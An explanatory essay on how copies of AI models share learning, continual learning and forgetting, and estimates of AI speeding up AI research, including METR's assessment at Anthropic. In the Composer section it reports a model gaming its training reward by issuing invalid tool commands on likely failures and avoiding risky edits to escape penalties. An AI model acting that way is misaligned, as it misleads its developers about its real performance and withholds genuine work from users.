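Developers use such checks to train models through trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. If the model succeeds on average once in 100 tries, 500 tries give a 99% chance of at least one success. If the model never succeeds, training has nothing to reinforce. Reading therefore still matters, because it gives the model enough skill to succeed occasionally.

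Trial and error conveys very little information per attempt. A verdict of right or wrong carries

*H* = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

bits on average, where *p* is the chance of success. This is at most one bit, and at *p* = 0.01 it is only 0.08. An attempt may run to 100,000 tokens, and the same amount of ordinary text would contain about 400,000 bits. Nobody would teach a model geography this way. But the verdict can be about something no human has ever written down, which reading can't offer.

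In 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules and no human games. Each side won about half the time, so each result carried close to one bit of information. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

A computer can score a Go game or check a Lean proof quickly and with very few resources, but testing a medical idea is slower and takes more resources. The fish oil trial needed 32 patients and weeks of treatment to test one idea, so testing a thousand such ideas generated by a model would require a thousand trials.

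## Can what one copy learns be passed to all the others?

During training, developers routinely pass what each copy of a model learns to all the others. After release, they normally don't change the weights, so a lesson from one session reaches other instances through shared notes or a later version. Both routes are slower and patchier than the sharing Geoffrey Hinton describes in his best-known argument that digital minds are superior.

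### Hinton's argument

Identical digital networks can share what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights. Hinton describes thousands of copies doing this as they study thousands of different datasets, so that each copy gains from what all of them studied. He thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. A teacher can't send a pupil the strengths of the connections in her brain, and they would be useless to him anyway because his neurons are connected differently.

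In a June 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Hinton said that a sentence contains perhaps 100 bits and that people are lucky to transfer 10 bits a second, while copies of a network transfer trillions. He concluded that the copies are billions of times better at sharing information. The abstract of a lecture he gave that month, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, has "millions of times" instead. He bases his figure for one exchange on the network's number of weights, or connections. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes him as saying that copies with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits", which is as many as in ten billion 100-bit sentences.

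### How copies learn together

Hinton has data-parallel training in mind. Suppose a model has a single weight, 2.40, and its prediction is that weight. Copy A processes an example whose correct answer is 5.4, and copy B processes one whose answer is 1.4. Each training step moves the weight a tenth of the way to the correct answer, so A computes a change of +0.30 and B computes a change of −0.10. The copies exchange these two numbers and both apply the average, +0.10. Both now have a weight of 2.50, although neither has processed the other's example.

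For *n* copies the rule is

*w*<sub>new</sub> = *w* − *η* × (*g*<sub>1</sub> + … + *g<sub>n</sub>*)/*n*,

where *η* sets the size of the step and *g<sub>k</sub>* is how steeply copy *k*'s penalty rises as the weight increases. With half the squared error as the penalty, *g* is −3 for A and +1 for B, and *η* is 0.1.

A single copy trained on both examples in one step would change in exactly the same way. Data-parallel training therefore amounts to one learner spread over many machines, and the copies never learn different things. It saves time, because a thousand copies process a thousand times as much text in an hour as one copy does.

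Extra copies bring diminishing returns. Averaging the changes from *n* copies shrinks the random error by a factor of the square root of *n*, so 100 copies give a change only ten times as precise as one copy's.

### Bits sent and knowledge gained

When copies of a model exchange weights, they transfer far more bits than the knowledge itself contains. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught language models invented facts one at a time, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets cold. In one version, they adjusted all of a model's roughly 4 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, that change takes up about 64 billion bits, while the fact is one sentence, or about 100 bits by Hinton's estimate.

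The new knowledge in a weight change can't exceed the information in the data that produced it. A million tokens of text is about 4 million characters, or 4 million bits at one bit per character. If a copy of a model with a trillion weights studied that much text, the resulting change would still fill 16 trillion bits. A person talking at 10 bits a second would need 111 hours to pass on 4 million bits, so the copies keep a large advantage over people. But the size of the advantage depends on how much each copy has studied, and the number of weights is a poor measure of that.

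Sending the weight change takes much more bandwidth than sending the million tokens of text would, but the other copies can apply it immediately, without processing the text. People can't share learning this way, since someone who hears a lecture still has to work out what it means.

### Training at distant sites

Sending that many bits is slow when the copies are far apart. Over a link of 100 gigabits a second, 16 trillion bits take 160 seconds. If each training step takes ten seconds to compute, the chips would be idle 94% of the time. Ordinary data-parallel training therefore needs extremely fast links, though Google used it across several data centres for Gemini 2.5.

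In 2023, Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), in which each site trains its own copy for 500 steps and then sends the total change in its weights. The sites average these totals and add some of the movement from earlier rounds, which keeps the weights moving in a consistent direction. All copies then resume training from the same new weights. In the example above, the chips would calculate for 5,000 seconds and then wait for 160 seconds, so they would be waiting about 3% of the time. With eight copies of a small language model, DiLoCo performed as well as training that exchanged changes at every step, with 500 times less communication.

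DiLoCo is closer to what Hinton describes than ordinary data-parallel training is, because the copies learn different things before they share. Averaging works here, as in model merging, because the copies recently started from the same weights.

A 2025 successor, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the weights in pieces while training continues and uses four bits for each number. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens. The training ran on up to 112 H100 chips across three continents, with about 400 times less communication than the ordinary method. INTELLECT-1 was small beside the leading models of its time, but its training worked with so little communication that most of the bits in an ordinary exchange must be redundant.

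### What happens after release

After release, developers normally update a model only by issuing a new version. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes how a company may collect feedback, fine-tune a new version, test it and then release it. Until then, if one instance finds that a customer's database writes dates in an odd format, that information isn't passed to the other instances.

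A March 2026 column in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews argues that Hinton gives the public the wrong idea about how copies of an AI share what they learn. It quotes his comparison of the copies to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever one of them learns. According to the column, models learn almost entirely before release, and users think otherwise because the software saves their conversations and puts them back into the context. The columnist doubts that live sharing is feasible. Data from different servers might push the same weight in opposite directions, and somebody would have to filter out jokes, mistakes and malicious messages. Rounding also differs between machines, so the copies don't do "exactly" the same calculation, contrary to what Hinton often says.

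The column is right about most released products, but copies do share what they learn during training, and every instance of a new version has what that version learned. Opposite signals are not an obstacle in principle, because data-parallel training routinely averages values such as +0.30 and −0.10. The copies don't have to be identical either. DiLoCo's copies differ after 500 steps and still average well, so rounding errors should matter very little. Filtering is a harder problem, because users' messages are much less reliable than text that a developer has selected.

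Hinton knows that released models don't learn while in use. Workday quotes him as saying that they lack "fast weights", connections that change quickly during use and then fade.

### Three routes to the other instances

Continual learning means acquiring new knowledge after the main training without losing the old. Developers can attempt it in three ways, each of which can also pass what one instance learns to the others.

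| Route | How soon others benefit | What it passes on well | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared notes | Minutes | Facts, rules and plans that fit into words | Instances have to find and read them in each session |
| Periodic retraining | Hours to months | Skills and habits that show up in many examples | Collecting data, then training and testing each version |
| Continuous updating of weights | Seconds or minutes, in principle | Possibly both | Loss of older knowledge, and constant testing |

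Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues describe memory features as already in wide use, and weight changes after deployment as still under research. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys a shift in research from changing the weights towards changing the surrounding software that holds the model's notes, saved skills and working rules.

### Shared notes

An agent can write what it has learned into a file that other instances read. Unlike weights, these notes also work between different models, because text is the kind of common format that Bostrom's memory sharing requires.

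A lot depends on what the agent writes down. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) deals with this problem, and Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes one of the company's tests, in which two Claude models played the video game Pokémon Red. In about 10,000 steps, the older Sonnet 3.7 wrote nearly a million characters in 413 files and won one badge. Fable 5 wrote 43,000 characters in ten files and won four. Sonnet 3.7 had recorded almost everything, including details that soon changed, and at one point it spent 17 steps in a row creating and deleting files. Fable 5 recorded only things the game didn't display, such as strategies it had tried. It is also a much more capable model, so its notes don't explain the whole difference.

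Short notes are also cheaper to share. At four characters per token, a million characters would nearly fill a 262,000-token context. Fable 5's notes take up about 11,000 tokens, which would cost each instance about 9 cents to read at Fable 5.2's price.

IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明* compares the same models with and without memory. On a test of questions about databases, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without it. Memory raised the smaller Sonnet 5.5's average from 0.644 to 0.833, well above Opus's score without memory.

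In May 2026, Anthropic released a preview of "dreaming", a scheduled review of past sessions and notes, as described in its *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, dreaming can read up to 100 sessions, remove duplicate and outdated notes, and write a new memory without changing the old one. Techzine's *Anthropic introduces “dreaming” for Claude Managed Agents* reports that it also looks for patterns across agents, so other agents can learn from one agent's mistake.

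IT之家 also reports a test in which Claude built a reference wiki from about 350,000 company documents. When Anthropic increased the dreaming from 2 sessions to 128, the share of 25 questions answered to the required standard rose from 13% to 48%.

*When Memories Get Good* argues that better notes are the default path to useful continual learning and that no theoretical breakthrough is needed. The results from 2026 fit that prediction fairly well. But notes can't contain what nobody can put into words, and an instance that reads about a skill hasn't practised it.

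### A new version every five hours

Retraining can pass on habits that would be hard to write down. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which the makers of the coding tool Cursor update their model Composer. They collect billions of tokens from users' sessions, turn the users' reactions into rewards and adjust all the weights. They then test the new checkpoint and release it if it has not become noticeably worse.

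In a comparison with live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the customer's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These modest gains reached every user of the new checkpoint. Of the released products described here, Composer comes closest to what Hinton describes. It also answers the doubt, raised in the OhmyNews column, that a company could learn from so many users at once.

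Not everything one copy learns reaches the others. Jackson and colleagues found the rewards so noisy that they needed large batches of sessions to make progress. Something one user explained once therefore probably won't change the model, though a problem that thousands of users run into will.

Composer also learned unwanted behaviors. The developers originally threw out sessions in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

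### Why new learning erases old

Continuous updating would let a model learn from each session as it happens. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old learning because both are stored in the same weights.

Suppose a model has two weights, both equal to 1, and predicts by adding the weights an example uses. An old example uses both, so the model correctly predicts 2. A new example uses only the first weight, and its correct answer is 3. Training on the new example raises the first weight to 3 and leaves the second unchanged. The model now gets the new example right, but its prediction for the old one is now 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

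The model could have stored both facts, since weights of 3 and −1 give the right answer for both examples. Training on the new example alone can't find these weights, because it leaves the second one unchanged. If the developer also keeps training on the old example, which researchers call replay, the model reaches 3 and −1.

Another approach makes important weights harder to change. Elastic weight consolidation, a DeepMind method from 2017 that IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* counts among the best known, trains on

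new penalty + (*λ*/2) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *F<sub>i</sub>*(*w<sub>i</sub>* − *w<sub>i</sub>*\*)<sup>2</sup>,

where *w<sub>i</sub>*\* is the old value of a weight, *F<sub>i</sub>* measures how much the old tasks depend on it, and *λ* sets how strongly the method protects old knowledge. Too high a value prevents the model from learning anything new.

Replay, which mixes a small amount of the original data into the new training data, makes forgetting manageable in periodic retraining. Hou and colleagues cite work in which models with up to 10 billion weights learned from large new collections of text this way and lost almost nothing. Replay is much harder to do after every conversation, because even a small update, such as someone's new office location, would require the model to rehearse a sample of everything it knows.

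### How well can models update their own weights?

O'Neill and colleagues tested the simplest case by teaching 20 invented facts, one after another, to a model with 4 billion weights. They then asked it about the first 19. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly after training on each fact as a bare statement, and 46% after training on 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences.

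Teaching ten later facts with varied examples raised accuracy on an earlier fact by about 38 percentage points, while the way the earlier fact was taught made no clear difference. In 54 cases in which the model failed every question about a fact, typically 69% of the original increase in the probability of the statement remained, measured on a logarithmic scale. So part of the problem is that the model fails to use information its weights still hold.

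The original model scored 91%, under more lenient marking, when the fact was in its prompt, so putting isolated facts in the prompt still works better than changing the weights.

*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting to the weights that score each possible next token. When a model trains on Korean text, many English tokens never appear, and every step pushes their scores down slightly. Adam, the usual training algorithm, rescales each push by its typical size, so tiny but steady pushes become full-sized changes. A one-line change to the algorithm removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in models with up to 12 billion weights, and the models learned the new material just as well. Combining this change with replay removed about 80% of the forgetting in a test with Korean.

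Other researchers have tried to imitate sleep, in which the brain seems to replay recent experiences and move them into long-term storage. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares present models to people with amnesia who keep their old memories but can't form new ones. From time to time, a model using the paper's method stops taking in new information, unlocks some unused weights and trains them to hold what was in its short-term memory. It then writes practice material for itself. Adding weights avoids overwriting the old ones, but the model has to keep growing.

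*Are we in a continual learning overhang?* argues that learning in the weights may be closer than most people assume. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicting that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Whether that came true depends on what counts as solving it. Agents now improve from one session to the next, mostly through notes, but O'Neill and colleagues' results suggest that learning in the weights is still unsolved, at least for small models.

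Updating a model continuously would have drawbacks even if the model never forgot anything. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies the main one as the loss of certification, because every safety review and customer's test applies to one set of weights. If the weights change every minute, nobody has tested the model that is running. Cursor's five-hour cycle includes time for tests, but not for weeks of outside review.

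### Private data, conflicting lessons and shared errors

Some of what one copy learns should not be passed to the others. If an instance learns a company's unreleased designs and the developer trains on that session, the model might reproduce them for a competitor. Sending only weight changes doesn't necessarily hide the data. In the one-weight example, anyone who knows the starting weight, the step size and copy A's change can calculate its private answer as 2.40 + 0.30/0.1 = 5.4. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu, Liu and Han recovered whole images and sentences from such changes in real networks. Averaging helps, because someone who sees only the combined change of +0.10 can work out only that the mean answer was 3.4.

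Private information is easier to contain in notes than in weights. Removing one customer's secret from a trillion weights may require going back to an earlier checkpoint, whereas a developer can keep notes within one customer's workspace. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* also describes a log that shows which session each note came from and lets developers delete material. But instances elsewhere can't learn from a note that stays inside one company, so privacy limits how widely copies can share what they learn, even where the technology would allow it.

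Lessons can also contradict each other. If the two copies in the one-weight example keep training, they settle on 3.4, which is wrong for both examples. A real network can learn to give different answers in different situations if the context distinguishes them. For example, if one company wants brief comments in its code and another wants long ones, the context has to show which company the code is for. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would avoid such conflicts but share less of what they learn.

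Errors spread between copies in the same ways as knowledge. In Anthropic's Pokémon test, Claude noted that a building stood east of a mountain when it was on the west side. Claude therefore believed it had already crossed the mountain, and fell off the same ledge three times. A process called dreaming compared the note with the session log and corrected it, and Claude then reached the next city in just under 2,000 steps. If a thousand instances had been using that note, all of them could have gone the wrong way.

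Suppose 1,000 people each have a 1% chance of learning something false. About ten will get it wrong, and the other 990 can correct them. If 1,000 AI instances instead rely on one note with the same 1% chance of error, the average number of errors is the same, but there is a 1% chance that every instance is wrong and none has the correct information. Once somebody notices the error, a correction can reach all 1,000 as quickly as the note did.

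## How much do these differences speed up the growth of capabilities?

Copying a trained AI worker in minutes should speed up research, because more workers can then look for ideas. But ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists were comparing these two effects long before anyone could run thousands of AI agents.

### More minds, more ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer argued that technology advances faster when there are more people. Each person has a small chance of inventing something, and everybody can use an invention once it exists, so twice as many people should produce inventions twice as fast. For most of history, better technology also let the land feed more people, who then invented more. If both claims are true, the population's percentage growth rate should rise in proportion to its size. Kremer found roughly this pattern in estimates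 covering a million years, up to about the 1960s.

World population took 123 years to grow from one billion to two and only 47 years to reach four, but the next doubling took 48 years. As people grew richer they chose to have fewer children, so better technology no longer led to faster population growth. AI has no equivalent of this choice. If a developer finds a way to run a model on half the chips, the same data centre can run twice as many copies that day.

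Nicholas Bloom and three other economists measured the opposing effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, the growth produced by a given amount of research halved about every 13 years.

### A model of the feedback

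Let *S* be the quality of AI software, which doubles when the same chips can do twice as much work of the same standard. Let *R* be research effort. A standard formula for the rate of improvement is

d*S*/d*t* = *c* × *R*<sup>*λ*</sup> × *S*<sup>1−*β*</sup>,

where *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* describes how well extra researchers add up. If *λ* is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the pace, and if it is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many. The exponent *β* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *S* gives the percentage growth rate, *c* × *R*<sup>*λ*</sup> × *S*<sup>−*β*</sup>.

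Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software lets those chips run proportionally more AI researchers, so *R* grows in proportion to *S*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *S*<sup>*λ*−*β*</sup>. Growth speeds up if *λ* is larger than *β* (*λ*/*β* > 1). Each doubling of *S* then takes 2<sup>*β*−*λ*</sup> times as long as the one before.

The table works through two invented cases, both with *λ* = 0.6 and a first doubling that takes 12 months.

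| Doubling | *λ*/*β* = 1.2 (*β* = 0.5) | *λ*/*β* = 0.8 (*β* = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 11.2 months | 13.3 months |
| 5th | 9.1 months | 18.2 months |
| 11th | 6 months | 34 months |
| 21st | 3 months | 96 months |

With a ratio of 1.2, the times for all future doublings add up to about 15 years, so the formula predicts infinitely good software by then. No real system can achieve that, so the ratio must fall at some point. The rate of acceleration also depends on the values of *λ* and *β*, not just their ratio. If *λ* were 0.3 and *β* 0.25, the ratio would still be 1.2, but each doubling would be only 3% shorter than the last.

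Copying can speed up progress a lot even when the ratio is below 1, because the stock of chips is also growing. In the 0.8 case, if people did all the research and their number doubled every year, software progress would settle at *λ*/*β* = 0.8 doublings a year. If AI did the research and the chips doubled every year, it would settle at *λ*/(*β* − *λ*) = 4 doublings a year, because every improvement in software also adds researchers. That is five times as fast, but the pace would not keep accelerating.

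### Estimates on both sides of one

When growth is steady, the ratio *λ*/*β* equals the growth rate of output divided by the growth rate of research effort. Bloom and colleagues put these rates at about 35% and 7% a year for chips, a ratio of about 5. Their figures for the US economy as a whole give a ratio of about 0.3. The ratio for AI software could plausibly be anywhere in between, so researchers have tried to measure it more directly.

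In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated a ratio of about 0.83 for the chess program Stockfish, which has public records of both the work put into it and how much it improved. The ratio is harder to estimate for language models. Epoch AI had found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or 1.5 times a year. The ratio is therefore 1.5 if research effort doubled once a year, and 0.75 if it doubled twice a year. Research staff and computing power for experiments grow at different rates, so the result depends partly on which one counts as effort.

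Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has made the best-known case for a software-driven acceleration. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that the ratio may well exceed 1, in which case AI systems that fully automated software research could speed up their own improvement without new chips. Later that year, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a midpoint of 1.2. Because that range includes values below 1, it leaves open whether growth would accelerate at all. They put the chance that such a process would compress more than three years of AI progress into one at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years in one at about 20%. They called these numbers guesses.

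### Experiments need chips too

Researchers also have to test their ideas, and in AI the tests run on the same scarce chips as the digital researchers. *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* (Inference Magazine, early 2025) makes a rough guess that an AI company uses 60% of its computing power to serve customers, 30% to train its next model and 10% to run experiments. It argues that running digital researchers would take chips away from experiments, so a company shouldn't run any until they have better ideas than its best people.

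That conclusion has not held up. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Agents were useful well before they had better ideas than people, because they write code and monitor experiments. The point about scarce experiments still holds, though, and several people have roughly quantified it.

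Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It makes the pace of software progress proportional to

(labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (computing power for research)<sup>0.45</sup>,

where labour includes work by both people and AI.

Two other clues suggest that computing power matters more. Inference Magazine quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini team who thought that ten times the computing power might make the programme five times faster, which implies an exponent of about 0.7 (10<sup>0.7</sup> ≈ 5). The other comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on the company's use of AI agents. When asked what they would trade to keep the agents for three months, OpenAI's researchers gave median answers of 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate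 question, 40% of its staff. If those two losses would hurt equally and the exponents add up to 1, the exponent is 0.59 for computing power and 0.41 for labour.

| Basis | Exponent for labour | Faster pace from 100 times the labour, with computing power fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's formula | 0.55 | 12.6-fold |
| OpenAI's survey | 0.41 | 6.6-fold |
| Remark by the Gemini researcher | 0.30 | 4-fold |

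These exponents are based on opinions, so their decimal places mean little. But all three imply that a hundredfold increase in labour would increase the pace of progress by much less than a hundredfold.

The same reasoning changes the threshold for acceleration. If software improvements multiply the labour but the number of experiments stays fixed, then *λ* in Greenblatt's formula is 0.55, and growth accelerates only if *β* is below 0.55. If better software multiplies the experiments as well, *λ* is 1 and *β* only has to be below 1. Davidson has argued for something closer to the second case, because AI researchers could choose experiments better, run them on smaller models and stop the failures early. But some ideas work in a small model and fail in a large one, and the largest models keep getting larger.

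Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data from leading AI companies to test whether labour can substitute for computing power, and got opposite answers depending on how they measured computing power. Labour could easily substitute for it when they measured it in the ordinary way, but the two had to grow together when they measured it by how many experiments it could support at the scale of the leading models. The disagreement about a software-driven acceleration therefore depends largely on whether small experiments can guide the design of large models.

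Experiments could become scarce. Dean (2025) forecasts in *Compute Forecast* that by the end of 2027 a leading company would use about 6% of its computing power to run a million copies of a very capable AI at 50 times human thinking speed, and 35% to run their experiments. If the company had the equivalent of 17 million H100 chips, as Dean expected, each copy would have about six chips for experiments. But each copy would do 50 days of thinking in a day, so it would have about three hours on one chip for every day of thought, far less than human AI researchers have usually had.

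### Why a thousand copies are not a thousand researchers

Some work has to happen in order. For example, research that depends on the result of a month-long training run has to wait for the run to finish, however many copies of the AI system are available. If 90% of a project can be divided among *n* copies and the other 10% can't, the project goes 1/(0.1 + 0.9/*n*) times as fast. Ten copies finish it 5.3 times as fast and a thousand copies 9.9 times as fast, and the speedup stays below 10 times however many copies are added.

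Copies also make the same mistakes. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. In one dataset, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If two models chose wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would agree a third of the time. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. Instances of a single model share all their weights, so their errors probably overlap even more.

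Suppose *n* copies each give an estimate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. Averaging them is as good as averaging

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent researchers. With a correlation of 0.5 they are worth two.

New ideas run out in a similar way. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) had a language model generate 4,000 research ideas for each of several topics, and only about 200 per topic were not duplicates. Switching to another company's model may not help much. Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most of the 1,250 answers described time as a river or, less often, a weaver.

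Whether a team of agents beats a single agent depends heavily on the task. In December 2025, Yubin Kim and colleagues, from Google and MIT among others, compared 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. On a financial analysis task that divides naturally into parts, a team with a coordinator scored about 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning task with interdependent steps, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Agents that worked separately and never checked each other's results let through far more errors than a team with a coordinator.

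Developers can reduce the duplication by giving copies different material to read, different instructions or different training. They can also use automatic checks to filter out faulty code and proofs, but there is no quick test of whether a research direction is good.

### Twice the pace at Anthropic

The best measurement so far of how much AI speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an evaluation organisation, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal test scores, computing budgets and staffing records, and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

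The main public evidence is an index that combines many test results into a single score. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. ("RSI" means recursive self-improvement, or AI improving the next AI.) Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check whether it would settle the question.

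METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration at the time of the report. That sounds modest beside the estimates of Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model. They rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. By Greenblatt's formula, 12 times the labour with no extra computing power would speed up software progress 3.9-fold. Either the employees overestimate the effect, or the gain covers only some of their work, or it is too recent to show in a year of test scores.

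Code counts are also inconclusive. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code a day as they had in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR estimates that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, although some colleagues disagree. Both figures could be right because coding is only part of a researcher's work. If a researcher spends 60% of the week coding and an agent makes that part eight times as fast, the whole week's work goes 2.1 times as fast.

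AI progress speeds up by less than researchers' productivity does, which shrinks the effect again. In April 2026 Greenblatt estimated, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, that making researchers four times as fast would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast. Greenblatt's best guess at the time was that researchers were actually working about 1.55 times as fast. OpenAI's survey suggests a similar speed-up for researchers. If a team would give up 40% of its staff to keep its agents, it must think the remaining 60% can do as much with agents as the whole team could without them, which makes each person 1.67 times as productive.

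Tadepalli accepts METR's measurement but disputes how METR divides the acceleration among its causes. Once AI makes researchers more productive, it becomes worthwhile for a company to buy more computing power for their experiments, and METR ruled out faster growth only in computing power for training, not for research. If AI multiplies labour by *K* and the company multiplies research computing power by *K* to match, progress speeds up by a factor of *K*<sup>0.55</sup> × *K*<sup>0.45</sup> = *K*, and labour accounts for 55% of that on a logarithmic scale. Applying this share to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to the extra computing power.

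I would treat 44% as only one end of a range. It assumes that a company can keep buying computing power at the same price, but extra chips have to come from a tight market or from capacity that serves paying customers. If Anthropic couldn't expand its experiments that fast, AI deserves more of the credit. In a sense, AI also caused the extra spending, because the experiments would have been worth less without agents to run them.

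### Strong where answers can be checked

Other measurements also show models improving fast, but mostly on work that a computer can mark. METR tracks the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours if the answers can be checked.

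AI systems do less well at tasks that require judgement. METR also asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI likewise found evidence of acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

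AI agents help with some research tasks much more than others, according to OpenAI's records of its own research. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. They succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code to serve models to users. OpenAI cautions that researchers may also have changed which tasks they give the agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

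In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues from such records that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do at work. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, agents can handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives task lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. If AI's performance on real work improved as fast as its performance on METR's tasks, it would close a 33-fold gap in about 18 months, but Naam finds that it is improving much more slowly.

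The agents can still be useful despite the gap, because a researcher can start ten attempts and keep the good ones. But somebody has to notice the failures that aren't obvious, which limits how far copies can replace researchers.

People also still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some researchers on the main phase of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one said the agent had contributed key insights. The growth model assumes that AI does all the research, so the feedback it describes has only partly begun.

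Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's research AI performs. According to Mint, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

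OpenAI's overall progress also looks less dramatic than Anthropic's. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (ixbt.com, 2026) reports that the company's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Epoch AI's own estimate for the industry is 14 points a year since late 2024. The two versions of the index differ, so the comparison is loose, but OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher, far less than double. Part of Anthropic's acceleration may have come from catching up with its rivals, as Naam suggests.

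### How much of this comes from copying?

If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, half of its present pace is an increase over the old rate. AI assistance accounts for 80% of that increase by METR's estimate and 44% by Tadepalli's reasoning, or 22% to 40% of the total pace. If the pace has actually risen only 1.4-fold, AI assistance accounts for 13% to 23% of the total. In either case, most of the present progress would still come from people, chips and money, even at the company with the strongest evidence of AI-driven research.

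Copying makes the AI share possible. Thirty thousand agents running day and night work as many hours as 126,000 full-time employees, and no company could train that many people in a few months. But developers could copy models just as easily in 2023, when research did not speed up in this way. Since then, each copy has become able to do more, and companies can afford to run more copies. Copying multiplies the value of a better model, so it explains the size of the speedup better than its timing.

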